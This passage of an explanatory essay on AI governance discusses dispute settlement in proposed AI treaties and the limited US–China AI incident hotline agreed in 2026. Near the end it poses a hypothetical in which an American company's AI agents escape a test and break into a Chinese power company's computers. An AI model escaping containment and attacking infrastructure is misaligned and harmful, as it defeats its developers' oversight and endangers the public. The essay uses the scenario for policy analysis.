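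A disagreement over what these conditions should be is an interest dispute, and Finke leaves the final word to the members so that the organisation can't impose terms that some of them consider too strict or too lax. This helps whichever government most wants to race, since it can refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. The later draft from Scher and colleagues has no end date, and any member of the Council can block a change, so a deadlock keeps the limits in place instead.

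Once members had accepted the conditions, deciding whether AI developers had met them would be a rights dispute, which suits arbitrators better. But the conditions that best measure safety are often hard to verify. A panel could easily count AI accidents, but a low count would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe, and a government that wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. A condition that scientists have learned to control advanced AI would measure safety more directly, but two honest panels could disagree about whether it had been met.

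### What the US–China hotline covers

The United States and China have actually agreed to much less. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

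Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for reporting incidents when he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, a few days earlier. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* links the proposal to fears about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Neither government had said what would count as an incident or which agency would use the channel. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and that the United States would not share its advances because it was far ahead.

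In November Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain what happens after an alert. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the hotline at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

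The hotline would do little about the suspected training run. The United States could call and ask about the building, but the September announcement did not oblige China to answer by a deadline, admit inspectors or accept anyone's ruling. Without an agreed limit on training, the run would not break any agreement between them, and China might reasonably say that a planned training run is not an incident.

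A quick call between governments would be more useful after an accident. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A call could help because both would want to avoid a war over a mistake.

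Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, said that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they outline a gradual route to the agreement. Its early steps include secure communication between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. These notices would give the two governments a record of each other's declarations, which an arbitrator could later compare with inspectors' findings.
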